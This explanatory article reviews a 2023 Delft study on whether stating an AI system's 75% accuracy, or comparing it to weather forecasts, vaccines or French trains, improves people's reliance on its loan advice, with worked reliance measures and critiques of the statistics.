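# How stating and explaining an AI system's accuracy affects reliance on its advice: the study by He, Buijsman and Gadiraju

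## What did the study ask, and how is reliance on AI advice measured?

In AI-assisted decision making, an AI system makes a prediction and a person makes the final decision. Some lenders, doctors and public employment services work this way. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) asked whether people make better use of such advice once they know how often the system is right. They also asked whether it helps to explain that figure with an everyday comparison, such as the accuracy of the five-day weather forecast. In two experiments with loan applications, neither the stated accuracy nor the comparison led people to rely on the advice more appropriately. In the first experiment, people who saw a comparison made less accurate decisions than everyone else.

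All three authors worked at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. Gaole He and Ujwal Gadiraju were in the Web Information Systems group, and Stefan Buijsman was in the section for ethics and philosophy of technology. Gaole He and Buijsman contributed equally to the study. Gadiraju later co-supervised Gaole He's dissertation, *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025), which reprints the study as its second chapter.

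He, Buijsman and Gadiraju studied stated accuracy, the share of correct predictions that users are told a system achieves. They asked how people's understanding of that figure affects their reliance on the system, and whether explaining the figure with an analogy changes that reliance. They suspected that people neglect good advice because a bare percentage means little to them.

### Reliance, trust and deciding twice

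Reliance is the behaviour of following an AI system's advice in one's final decision, while subjective trust is an attitude that researchers measure by questionnaire. He and colleagues expect trust to influence reliance, especially where a system is too complex for its users to understand fully. But as He notes in the dissertation, someone may follow a system without trusting it, simply to avoid responsibility for an unpleasant decision. An earlier user study by Buçinca and colleagues also found that people's subjective ratings did not predict how well they performed on real decision tasks. He and colleagues therefore made reliance the main outcome of the Delft study and used trust to help interpret it.

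Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, and over-reliance means accepting wrong advice. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and keeping one's own answer when it is wrong. This standard is demanding because people don't know which advice is wrong when they decide whether to follow it. He and colleagues also give a weaker version, in which people follow the system where it is more accurate than they are. The difference matters because a stated accuracy of 75%, which describes the system over many cases, helps people judge how much weight its advice deserves in general but not which particular loan applicant it has misjudged.

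To measure reliance, a researcher has to know what the person would have done without the advice, because a final answer that matches the advice may be coincidence. The person therefore decides in two stages, first alone and then after seeing the same case with the advice. This procedure is common in the field, but it may itself affect reliance. *Knowing About Knowing*, an experiment on logic puzzles by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), lists it among the "cognitive forcing functions" that Buçinca and colleagues introduced to reduce over-reliance. An experiment that uses it could well find more under-reliance than there would be in a workplace where the advice is on the screen from the start.

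### Six measures and a worked example

As a made-up example, suppose a person accepts or rejects ten loan applications with help from an AI system that is right about seven of them. The person keeps their first answer whenever the system's advice agrees with it.

| Advice | Person's first answer | Cases | Final answer matches advice | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 3 | 3 | 3 |
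| Right | Wrong | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 10 | 7 | 6 |

The person and the system initially disagree in the six cases in the second and third rows. In the last row both are wrong, and they give the same wrong answer because there are only two possible answers. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju use six measures, including relative positive AI reliance (RAIR) and relative positive self-reliance (RSR).

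| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final decisions that match the advice, out of all decisions | 7/10 = 0.7 |
| Switch fraction | Changes to the advice, out of all initial disagreements | 3/6 = 0.5 |
| Accuracy | Correct final decisions, out of all decisions | 6/10 = 0.6 |
| Accuracy under initial disagreement | Correct final decisions among the initial disagreements, out of all initial disagreements | 3/6 = 0.5 |
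| RAIR | Changes to the advice, out of the cases where the person starts wrong and the advice is right | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| RSR | First answers kept, out of the cases where the person starts right and the advice is wrong | 1/2 = 0.5 |

Accuracy here is the number of correct final decisions divided by all decisions, as He and colleagues define it in *Knowing About Knowing*. The formula in the published study mistakenly divides by the number of initial disagreements, which would give the person in the example a perfect score of 6/6 despite four wrong decisions.

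The agreement fraction is the crudest of the six measures. In four of the seven matches the person already had the same answer, and in two of the seven the advice was wrong. A fraction of 0.7 therefore doesn't show that reliance is perfectly calibrated, or matched to the system's accuracy, even though that accuracy is also 0.7. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, considered switching the stricter measure, but they counted it as a percentage of all trials, so their figures are not directly comparable with switch fractions. *Why not both?* (2023), another study of human-AI collaboration, discusses the pitfalls of using agreement or switch percentages to measure trust.

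Switching has a weakness of its own, because it lumps good changes together with bad ones. Of the three switches in the example, two repair a mistake and one creates a mistake. RAIR and RSR separate them: a low RAIR indicates under-reliance and a low RSR over-reliance. In a task with two possible answers, they also determine how much the advice helps. Let *a* be the number of cases where only the advice is right and *b* the number where only the person is right. The change in correct decisions is then

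*a* × RAIR − *b* × (1 − RSR),

which here comes to 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. The person had five correct answers alone and has six with the advice.

That is an improvement, but always following the advice would have given seven correct decisions. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses this kind of benchmark, the better of always following the human and always following the AI. Perfectly appropriate reliance would have given nine correct decisions, all but the one that both the person and the system got wrong. Always following the advice gives an RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, the worst possible score for self-reliance, yet it leads to more correct decisions than the person in the example made. Someone who cannot tell good advice from bad does best by always following the system when it is the more accurate of the two. Greater reliance can therefore raise accuracy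 even if people get no better at judging when to rely on the advice.

RAIR and RSR are also calculated from few cases. The RSR in the example depends on two decisions, and RSR can't be calculated for a person whose initial answer is never right when the system is wrong. One person's score after ten cases is therefore unreliable, though averages over many people are steadier.

### The puzzle from speed dating

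The idea that people don't use accuracy figures properly predates the study by He, Buijsman and Gadiraju. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to predict the outcomes of forty real speed dates. For each one, participants read about the dater and the date, including how the dater had rated the date's attractiveness, sincerity and other traits, and guessed whether the dater wanted a second meeting. They then saw a machine learning model's prediction and could revise their guess. Some participants were told nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it was 60, 70, 90 or 95% on earlier data. Halfway through, everyone saw their own score so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

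All groups saw identical predictions, so differences between them had to come from the stated accuracy. The researchers did this without deception by building four models that achieved the four stated accuracies on a separate set of 500 daters, then picking forty dates on which all four made the same predictions. They also varied the stakes by offering some participants a bonus of ten cents for each correct final answer, which made no detectable difference.

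Before the halfway feedback, the stated accuracy accounted for 3.6% of the variation in the agreement fraction and 6.1% of the variation in the switch fraction. People who had read 60% or 70% behaved much like those who had read no figure, and nearly all the significant differences were between these groups and the groups who had read 90% or 95%. In a summary of the same experiment, He and colleagues put agreement at about 75% for people given no stated accuracy and at only about 80% for those given 90% or 95%. Without a stated accuracy, people who initially disagreed with the model switched about 30% of the time.

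After the feedback, the share of the variation explained by stated accuracy fell to 0.7% for agreement and 1.4% for switching. By then people also knew the model's observed accuracy, meaning how often it had been right in the cases they saw. He and colleagues overstate the result when they write that observed accuracy cancelled out the effect of stated accuracy, because Yin and colleagues still found a significant effect after the feedback. In a second experiment, the effect disappeared only among people who learned that the model had got just 55% of the first twenty dates right. In a follow-up, *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) found that stated and observed accuracy both generally did more than the model's confidence to make people willing to follow it.

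Agreeing 80% of the time with a system that is supposedly right 95% of the time can greatly reduce a person's accuracy. If someone can't tell which predictions are wrong and rejects a fifth of them at random, they will be right in 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77 of cases in a yes-or-no task, compared with 0.95 if they followed every prediction. Real people do not reject advice at random, and anyone who can spot the errors will be more accurate if they reject those predictions. Few people in the speed-dating experiment seem to have been able to do this, since only 68 of the 1,994 were at least as accurate as the model in the first half.

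A high figure may have moved participants so little because they did not grasp what it implied. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), a study in which people tried to detect deception with a machine's help, gives that reading some support. There, stating any accuracy raised people's trust in the machine's predictions, even 50%, the success rate of a coin toss. When the researchers explained the 50% as a frequency, its effect nearly vanished, as it should have. Yin and colleagues ended their paper by calling for studies of different ways to put accuracy in context.

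### Why analogies looked promising

An analogy maps the structure of something familiar onto something unfamiliar. Someone told that a task is like finding a needle in a haystack can infer that the task is hard. Similarly, if a system's accuracy is compared with that of the weather forecast, people can use their years of experience with forecasts to get a sense of how often the system fails. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju believed they were the first to use analogies to explain a measure of an AI system's performance.

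Their optimism came mostly from research on health risks. In *Using analogies to communicate information about health risks*, Galesic and García-Retamero (2013) tested comparisons with familiar safeguards, such as flu vaccines and car alarms. He and colleagues report that these comparisons improved people's answers to medical problems. They helped people with high numeracy (ease and skill with numbers) on the difficult problems and less numerate people on the easy ones. Familiarity with the thing used for comparison also ranked high among the features that made an analogy helpful.

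Other results were weaker. Barilli, Savadori and colleagues (2010), in *From chance to choice*, asked people to picture a small probability as the chance of drawing a winning ball from a jar. This made both good and bad events seem less likely, such as winning a million euros or catching malaria on a trip to Africa. In a second experiment, only a "forced" version of the analogy had any effect. He and colleagues report that ratings on a seven-point scale fell from 3.5 to 2.5 for a risk of 1 in 100 and from 3.1 to 2.1 for a risk of 1 in 900. The gap between the two ratings stayed at 0.4, so the analogy made both risks feel smaller without helping people tell a larger risk from a smaller one. One proposed explanation is that few people have much experience of drawing balls from jars.

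Pighin, Savadori and colleagues (2013), in *Using Comparison Scenarios to Improve Prenatal Risk Communication*, did find that a comparison helped people tell risk levels apart, but only if they were highly numerate. Participants read about a woman receiving a prenatal test result and judged her risk of a chromosomal anomaly in the fetus. Their judgements did not differ significantly between risks as far apart as 1 in 5,390 and 1 in 110 until the researchers added a scenario with two numbers for comparison. This scenario was more a reference point than an analogy. Later focus groups in *Option talk and risk communication with people with limited health literacy* had similar results. Some general practitioners liked to compare medical risks with everyday ones, but people with limited health literacy did not find such comparisons useful.

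The health studies were weak evidence that analogies would improve decisions made with an AI system. They mostly measured how people judged a risk or solved a problem on paper, not whether people acted on advice, and their results differed on who benefits. He and colleagues predicted that an analogy would change reliance more than the percentage alone, and that its effect would depend on numeracy and on familiarity with the comparison. They thought numerate people might already understand 75% well enough, so the analogy would help people less comfortable with numbers, the same group that the prenatal scenarios had failed to help.

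## How were the two experiments run, and what did they find?

To find out whether people rely on an AI system differently when they better understand its stated accuracy, He and colleagues had participants accept or reject loan applications from a public dataset. Each application listed twelve features, including the applicant's income, the size of the loan and whether the applicant had a credit history. Almost all of this information was numerical, which made the task suitable for studying numeracy.

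Before collecting data, the researchers registered their three predictions about analogies and a fourth, that stating the accuracy would itself affect reliance.

### Ten applications and three versions of the advice

He, Buijsman and Gadiraju recruited 316 people through Prolific, an online platform where people take part in research for pay. They excluded two who failed an attention check and 33 who finished in under seven minutes. The remaining 281 had an average age of 27, and about 70% were women. Each person earned £1.50, plus £0.10 for every correct decision.

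Participants first rated their own skill with numbers. The researchers used self-ratings instead of a maths test because earlier work had found that people dislike such tests. Participants then saw two example applications and judged ten others in random order, first alone and then again with the system's advice. Afterwards, they completed a questionnaire about trust in automation. Participants received no feedback between cases, so they could not directly learn the system's observed accuracy.

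The three groups differed only in the message that came with the advice.

| Group | People | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 87 | "The system chooses to accept/reject this application" |
| Stated accuracy | 92 | "The accuracy of the system is 75%", followed by the advice |
| Stated accuracy and analogy | 102 | The system is 75% accurate, "about as accurate as the five day weather forecast", followed by the advice |

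In the analogy group, participants read that the system was about as reliable as something else: the weather forecast for 31 people, the AstraZeneca covid vaccine for 35, and the punctuality of French trains for 36. The comparisons were roughly true. A European Commission report put the punctuality of French trains at 75%, and five-day forecasts are typically right about as often. The vaccine's effectiveness was roughly 70% against Delta, the dominant variant at the time, and a little higher against earlier variants. The researchers expected participants to be most familiar with the vaccine and least familiar with the trains.

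The researchers chose 75% after a pilot in which 20 people judged the ten applications without any advice. They were right only 43% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. They got 68% of the easy applications right and 20% of the difficult ones. A system with an accuracy of 75% would clearly help such people, but it would also make enough mistakes to hurt the results of anyone who followed it blindly. The researchers argue that participants would have faced less uncertainty about whether to follow the advice if the figure had been 90% or 95%. Because participants saw no other figure, the experiment can show whether a stated accuracy of 75% changes people's behaviour, but not whether they would respond differently to 60% or 95%.

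### The group with analogies was the least accurate

Neither the percentage nor the analogy significantly affected reliance. The three groups did not differ significantly in agreement fraction, switch fraction, accuracy under initial disagreement, RAIR or RSR. This doesn't rule out a small effect, because the researchers had planned for a 90% chance of detecting a moderate difference, one that explains about 6% of the variation in a measure. The effect of stated accuracy on agreement in the speed-dating experiment was smaller than that.

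The accuracy of people's final decisions did differ, averaging 0.54 with the advice alone, 0.55 with the stated accuracy and 0.48 with the analogy (*H*(2) = 11.42, *p* = 0.003). If the messages made no difference, gaps this large would appear in about three in a thousand experiments. The result is still significant after a strict correction for testing six measures, which lowers the usual threshold of 0.05 to about 0.008. The effect is modest. On average, people in the analogy group got 0.6 or 0.7 fewer applications right out of ten than people in the other groups, and the difference between the groups accounts for about 3% of the variation in accuracy. The other two groups did not differ significantly from each other (*p* = 0.345).

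The published figures make it hard to tell how the analogy group lost accuracy. Its members may have rejected more good advice, accepted more bad advice, or started with worse answers. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju give no group averages for the reliance measures or for the accuracy of first answers. Their discussion refers to a decline in reliance in the analogy group, but their tests found no significant decline.

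Subjective trust didn't explain the loss either. In a questionnaire, participants reported how reliable the system seemed, how well they felt they understood it, what they thought of its developers' intentions and how much they trusted it. The groups gave similar answers on all four (the lowest *p* was 0.309).

People's general propensity to trust automated systems mattered much more than the message they read. It accounted for 38% of the variation in trust in this system. It also correlated positively with the agreement fraction (*r* = 0.277), the switch fraction (*r* = 0.271) and RAIR (*r* = 0.266), and negatively with RSR (*r* = −0.177), so more trusting people accepted more of both good and bad advice. Overall, they made more accurate decisions (*r* = 0.203). However, participants answered the questions about general propensity after the task, so those who had found the advice convincing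 may have answered more favourably.

Numeracy had no significant effect. Within the analogy group, its correlations with accuracy and with all the reliance measures were between -0.1 and 0.1. Across all three groups, the quarter of participants who rated themselves most numerate got 50% of their decisions right and the least numerate quarter got 55%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.248). These are imperfect tests of the hypothesis that numeracy alters the effect of an analogy, which would require comparing how numeracy relates to reliance with and without an analogy. Participants also rated their numeracy fairly highly (4.48 out of 6 on average), so the sample probably included few people who really struggle with percentages.

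### What participants thought of the analogies

Familiarity with the analogy domain, the everyday thing used as the comparison, had no significant effect on reliance, but it did affect how useful people found the analogy. On a five-point scale, the people most familiar with their domain rated the analogy's usefulness at 4.00 on average, and the least familiar rated it at 2.06. People who were more familiar with their domain also felt they understood the system better. The usefulness ratings were 3.74 for the weather forecast, 3.34 for the vaccine and 2.42 for the trains.

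These ratings measure only how well participants felt they understood the accuracy figure. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju acknowledge that they had no objective measure of understanding, such as a question about how many mistakes to expect in twenty cases. This is a serious gap in a study about whether understanding the figure changes reliance, because a person can find a comparison helpful and still not grasp what it implies.

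The researchers also asked the analogy group for written comments. They classed 32 as positive, 57 as negative and four as neutral, and nine people gave no opinion. Of the people who commented positively, twelve credited the familiar point of reference, ten said the analogy made the accuracy easier to understand, and three said it gave them a better sense of the risk.

Of the 57 critics, fourteen thought the percentage was clear enough by itself. Another fourteen couldn't use the analogy because they didn't know its domain well enough. One wrote, "I've never experienced the punctuality of a French train". Nine found the analogy too vague to help with a decision, and five found it irrelevant to loans.

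Eight critics distrusted the analogy domain, which suggests that some people took away a different figure from the one on the screen. One wrote, "I find the weather forecast to be wrong most of the time". For this person, a comparison meant to convey 75% conveyed less than 50%. They said they didn't trust forecasts seven days ahead, although the comparison was with the five-day forecast. Another participant didn't believe the comparison with French trains because they thought the trains were highly efficient.

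### How often was the advice right?

The published study is unclear about how accurate the advice was. To choose the ten applications, the researchers trained a linear regression, a simple statistical model, on the whole dataset. They picked six applications that the model classified correctly, with high, medium or borderline confidence, and four that it got wrong. If participants saw the model's predictions, the advice was right in six of the ten cases. Yet in the results section the researchers report seven, and call that consistent with the stated 75%.

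For each application, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju report the share of participants' errors that came from accepting wrong advice and the share that came from rejecting right advice. Both kinds of error appear on all ten applications. On one of the easiest, for example, the shares were 79.2% and 20.8%. If everyone had seen the same advice on that application, only one kind of error would have been possible. Unless the breakdown is mistaken, different participants must have seen different advice on the same application.

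The published averages fit seven correct predictions in ten better than six. Participants made 4.8 errors in ten cases, about 2.4 by accepting wrong advice and 2.4 by rejecting right advice. Their agreement fraction was about 0.7, so they ended up disagreeing with the advice in about three cases. They rejected right advice in 2.4 of those cases and wrong advice in the other 0.6. Adding the 2.4 cases in which they accepted wrong advice gives three wrong predictions in ten. If there had been four, the agreement fraction would have been about 0.6.

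Two more averages allow a rough reconstruction of a typical participant's ten cases. RAIR was about 0.39, so the 2.4 rejections of correct advice were about three fifths of the cases where the participant started wrong and the advice was right, and there must have been about four such cases. Participants also changed 22% of their answers, nearly always to match the advice, so they initially disagreed with it in a little over five cases.

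| Advice | First answer | Cases | Final answer matches advice | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Right | Wrong | 4.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Total | | 10 | 7.0 | 5.2 |

On this estimate, participants' first answers were right in 4.3 cases out of ten, as in the pilot. The advice helped them get about one more case in ten right, but accepting all of it would have added nearly three. They ended up agreeing with about 80% of the wrong predictions but only about 65% of the right ones. Their own first answers were wrong more often than right, so wrong advice tended to confirm what they already thought.

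In the dissertation, He repeats the case selection, the seven-out-of-ten figure and the breakdown of errors without resolving the conflict. The study's public files may resolve it. *User Interaction Dataset for CSCW 2023 paper* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2025) contains the code, the interfaces and participants' decisions before and after the advice.

The comparison between the three groups doesn't depend on whether the wrong predictions came only on difficult applications or also on easy ones, provided that all three groups received advice generated in the same way. But it does affect what participants thought of the system. Few people would have noticed the errors if they came only on difficult applications. If they also came on easy ones, some participants saw the system misjudge an applicant whose case looked obvious, which may have made them doubt its other advice.

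### A second experiment with all three analogies

He and colleagues ran a follow-up experiment to test whether people's attitudes to particular analogy domains had obscured an effect in the first experiment, where each person in the analogy group saw only one domain. This time everyone saw all three domains, and the researchers inserted the wrong predictions by hand. They recruited 261 new participants through Prolific and kept 248, whose average age was 38.

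Each person judged twelve applications in three blocks of four, with a different analogy domain for each block, in shuffled order. All twelve applications were borderline cases for the regression model, and each block contained exactly one wrong prediction, so the advice really was 75% accurate. Before each block, participants rated on six-point scales how familiar they were with the domain, how much they trusted it and how confident they were in putting a number on it.

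| Analogy domain | Familiarity | Trust | Confidence in estimating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| French trains | 1.70 | 3.57 | 2.77 |
| Five-day weather forecast | 5.08 | 3.85 | 3.79 |
| AstraZeneca vaccine | 4.65 | 4.36 | 4.00 |

All the differences between the trains and the other two domains were significant, and the gap in familiarity was very large. But the researchers found no significant difference between the domains in accuracy or in any of the reliance measures, with *p*-values from 0.24 to 0.91, even though most people knew almost nothing about one comparison and knew another from daily life.

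Everyone in the second experiment saw analogies, so it could compare one analogy domain with another but not an analogy with a bare percentage. The more familiar domains brought no detectable advantage. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju write that the experiment confirmed that analogies are not sufficient for appropriate reliance, but it could not have repeated the first experiment's main finding, that the analogy group was less accurate.

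Even the comparison of domains has weaknesses. The percentage was 75% in every block, so someone who had already understood it from the weather forecast had nothing more to learn from the trains. That would shrink any difference between the domains after the first block. RSR was also a very coarse measure here, because each block contained only one wrong prediction.

General propensity to trust automation again correlated positively with agreement fraction, though more weakly than before (*r* = 0.151). He and colleagues also report a very small correlation between confidence and RAIR (*r* = 0.087, *p* = 0.017). They take this to mean that people with more confidence in the AI system rely on it more appropriately. But the question was about confidence in estimating the punctuality of trains, the accuracy of forecasts or the effectiveness of a vaccine, not about the AI system. The *p*-value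 also suggests that the researchers treated each person's three blocks as independent observations, which overstates the evidence for such a weak correlation.

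## Why did stating and explaining the accuracy not improve decisions?

He and colleagues concluded that participants understood the stated accuracy of 75% well enough but thought they could do better themselves, perhaps because 75% seemed rather low to them. They reached this conclusion largely by ruling out other explanations. Neither numeracy nor familiarity with the analogy domain detectably affected reliance, subjective trust was similar in all three groups, and some critics of the analogies said the percentage was already clear.

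A little probability shows why this would matter. Suppose the system is right with probability *p*, the person is right with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. The probability that it is the system is

*p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)],

which is more than one half whenever *p* is greater than *q*. Someone who is right 43% of the time, like the people in the pilot, should expect a system with 75% accuracy to be right in 80% of their disagreements. Someone who believes they are right 80% of the time will expect it to be right in only 43%, and will keep their own answer. Both may understand the 75% perfectly. A better explanation of *p* does not help a person who is mistaken about *q*.

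The researchers link this mistake to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who are bad at a task to overrate their performance. They say they can't attribute all the under-reliance to it, but they cite other experiments that support the link. In one by Green and Chen, people making loan and pretrial decisions could not judge their own accuracy. In the speed-dating experiment, people relied more on the model after seeing their own score next to the model's, which was usually better.

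He and colleagues also suggest that the analogy group did worst because analogies made people more aware that the system could be wrong, so following its advice felt riskier than trusting their own answer.

Both parts of this argument lack direct evidence, because the researchers did not ask participants how many applications they thought they had judged correctly or how risky the advice seemed to them.

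### How much under-reliance was there?

Participants' errors were split almost evenly between rejecting right advice (49.3%) and accepting wrong advice (50.7%), whereas overconfident people would be expected to reject too much advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes both errors as common when AI systems advise people.

Participants also ended up agreeing with wrong advice more often (about 80% of the time) than with right advice (about 65%). If the advice was right in only six cases out of ten, the rates would be 72% for wrong advice and 68% for right advice.

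An agreement fraction of 0.695 nearly matches the accuracy of a system that is right 70% of the time. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues show in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that such a match is the wrong goal for someone who can't tell good advice from bad. If that person follows 70% of the system's advice, they can expect to be right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 of cases, compared with 0.70 if they follow all of it.

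Matching agreement to the system's accuracy helps only people who can spot its errors. If a system is 70% accurate and a person agrees with it 70% of the time, the person's accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which predictions they reject. Below a certain level of agreement, a person can't be more accurate than the system, however well they choose what to reject. That level is 40% for a system with 70% accuracy and 80% for one with 90% accuracy.

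The loan participants had an accuracy of 0.52, lower than the roughly 0.58 they would have had by accepting the same share of advice at random. Schoeffer and colleagues expected such results to be rare in practice. This one occurred partly because wrong advice often matched participants' own first answers.

Laypeople in another study did better at judging loans. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) reports on 121 people who judged twelve applications from a lending website, with advice that was right in eight cases. Participants followed 82% of the right advice and 65% of the wrong advice, and their accuracy was 66%, about the same as the system's. They were not told the system's accuracy, but they had practised on three loans with feedback, including one that the system got wrong. They also saw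 the advice from the start instead of deciding alone first. Any of these differences could explain the better result, as could the choice of applications, since the Delft researchers deliberately included some on which people did very badly.

A low score combined with many errors from accepting bad advice is a familiar puzzle. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* attributes it to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which mixes up two problems: following the system too much or too little overall, and following it in the wrong cases. The framework measures reliance only where the person and the system initially disagree. It then calculates the score an ideal decision-maker could get if they had to accept the advice as often as the real person did. The reliance loss is the gap between that score and the best possible score. The discrimination loss is the gap between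 that score and the person's actual score, which shows how much the person lost by following the advice in the wrong cases.

The published data aren't enough to calculate the two losses for the loan experiment, but the reconstruction of a typical participant's ten cases gives a rough idea. Participants initially disagreed with the advice in about 5.3 cases, and the advice was right in about four of those. Someone who couldn't tell good advice from bad should therefore have switched every time. Participants switched in about 2.3 of the 5.3 cases, or 43%.

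By this standard, participants under-relied heavily. The even split of errors hides this because it counts every wrong answer that matched the advice as an error of reliance. In about 1.7 of these 2.4 cases, participants had already made the same mistake on their own. Only about 0.7 came from giving up a right answer, compared with 2.4 errors from refusing good advice. So there is under-reliance that overestimation could explain.

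Under-reliance matters more in some tasks than in others. Guo and colleagues, who developed the framework, reanalysed an experiment that used questions from a law school admission test and found that nearly all the loss came from poor discrimination. In the deception study, where people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, those who saw the system's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw a heatmap explanation. An overall accuracy figure is the same for every review, so it is hard to see how it could help anyone discriminate.

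### Did people overrate themselves?

Few participants in the loan experiment could have been certain that they were better than the system, since 83.6% switched to its advice at least once. On the reconstructed figures, they gave up about half of their right first answers when the system wrongly contradicted them, but only about 40% of their wrong first answers when it was right to contradict them. General overconfidence can explain why they switched too rarely, but it would make people keep right and wrong answers alike, so it can't explain why they were more likely to switch when the system was wrong.

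Participants who rated themselves most numerate had slightly lower agreement and accuracy than those who rated themselves least numerate. He and colleagues suggest that the most numerate group might have overrated their skill. But none of the differences between the groups was significant, and the difference in RSR doesn't fit this explanation. The average RSR was 0.35 in the most numerate quarter and 0.44 in the least numerate, whereas people who trust their own judgement too much should be better at resisting wrong advice and so have a higher RSR.

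*Knowing About Knowing* reports a more direct test. He and colleagues recruited 314 people through Prolific and kept the 249 who passed every attention check. Participants answered multiple-choice logic questions, such as which of four statements would most strengthen a doctor's argument about ulcer rates. They answered each question alone and then again with advice from an AI system. The questions came in two batches of six, and the advice was right on four in each batch. After each batch, participants estimated how many of their final answers were correct.

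In the first batch, 101 people overestimated their score. The researchers compared them with the people who had guessed correctly and those who had guessed too low.

| Measure | Underestimated | Accurate | Overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Agreement fraction | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Switch fraction | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| RAIR | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| RSR | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

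People who overestimated their score switched to the advice much less often, as the overestimation account predicts. But the comparison can't show that overconfidence was the cause, because the researchers defined the groups by subtracting people's actual scores from their estimates. Suppose everyone guesses that they will get four out of six. Someone who rejects good advice and gets three has overestimated their score, while someone who uses the advice well and gets five has underestimated it. They made the same estimate but ended up in different groups because they used the advice differently. In line with this, 73% of the least accurate quarter of participants overestimated their score, compared with 11% of the most accurate quarter.

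The estimates also covered final answers, which participants gave after seeing the advice, so a person who expected to get five out of six may have been confident in the system's help rather than in their own skill. The people who overestimated their score had the lowest RSR as well as the lowest RAIR. Like the loan participants, they rejected good advice and also gave way to bad advice.

The researchers gave about half the participants a tutorial between the two batches to test whether correcting people's self-assessment would change their reliance. The tutorial consisted of four questions with feedback. Anyone who answered wrongly saw the correct answer and an explanation of why their choice was wrong. The other participants answered the same questions without feedback. Half the participants in each group also saw highlighted passages that explained the system's advice, but these made no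 significant difference.

The tutorial seemed to improve self-assessment. Among the 87 people who took it after misjudging their first score, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. How their decisions changed depended on whether they had overestimated or underestimated that first score.

| Measure | Overestimated at first (50 people) | Underestimated at first (37 people) |
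|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.46 → 0.51 | 0.73 → 0.55 |
| Switch fraction | 0.31 → 0.36 | 0.47 → 0.48 |
| RAIR | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.68 → 0.45 |
| RSR | 0.29 → 0.52 | 0.72 → 0.30 |

None of the improvements among people who had overestimated themselves met the researchers' significance threshold of 0.0125, although those in RAIR and RSR would have met the usual 0.05. The losses among people who had underestimated themselves were large and significant. The researchers suggest that the tutorial gave these people an inflated sense of their own ability, or put them off the system by showing them its mistakes. The system's advice was wrong on two of the four tutorial questions, so it looked less accurate there than it was. But these participants switched to the advice as often as before, and neither explanation accounts for why they got worse at choosing when to switch.

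Much of this pattern could have appeared without any tutorial. People who do unusually well or badly on six questions tend to score closer to their usual level on the next six, an effect known as regression to the mean. This would lower scores among those who had underestimated themselves, most of whom had high scores, and raise them among those who had overestimated themselves. It could also account for some of the improvement in self-assessment, because the researchers looked only at people whose first estimates were wrong. To separate the tutorial's effect from regression, they would have had to compare each group with similar people who got no feedback.

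Random assignment allows a fairer comparison of everyone who took the tutorial with everyone who did not. In the second batch, the researchers found no significant difference in accuracy (*p* = 0.122) or in any measure of reliance. They think the tutorial had opposite effects on different people, which cancelled out. That is possible, but a simpler possibility is that the tutorial had little effect on people's decisions. The experiment links overestimation with low reliance but does not establish that one causes the other.

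### Did the analogies make the advice seem riskier?

There is less evidence for the risk explanation. He and colleagues quote a participant who said the weather analogy had helped them decide whether to trust the advice completely, but only three of the 102 people in the analogy group made such comments. At least one person drew the opposite lesson from the vaccine analogy, writing, "I would get a vaccine with 75% efficacy."

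Earlier research on analogies also doesn't clearly support the idea that they heighten the sense of risk. Barilli and colleagues found that small risks felt smaller when compared to drawing a ball from a jar. If an analogy did the same to a 25% chance of error, people should have relied on the system more. He and colleagues cite two studies to support their explanation, but elsewhere they describe those studies as showing that people stop relying on a system after seeing it make a mistake, which is different from reading an analogy that compares its reliability to that of a French train.

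The size of the analogy group's loss is also hard to explain by wariness alone. On the reconstructed averages, participants switched about 2.3 times each, which gained them 1.6 right answers and lost them 0.7, a net gain of about 0.4 per switch. The analogy group got about 0.65 fewer applications right than the other groups. To lose that many just by making fewer switches of every kind, its members would have had to make about 1.7 fewer each, and so switch less than half as often as everyone else. The researchers would almost certainly have detected such a difference, but they found no significant difference in switching or agreement.

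A smaller change could have harmed decisions just as much if it affected responses to right and wrong advice differently. It would be enough for people to follow the advice equally often overall, but accept right advice about 0.3 fewer times in ten cases and wrong advice about 0.3 more times. An analogy that confused or distracted people might have this effect, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

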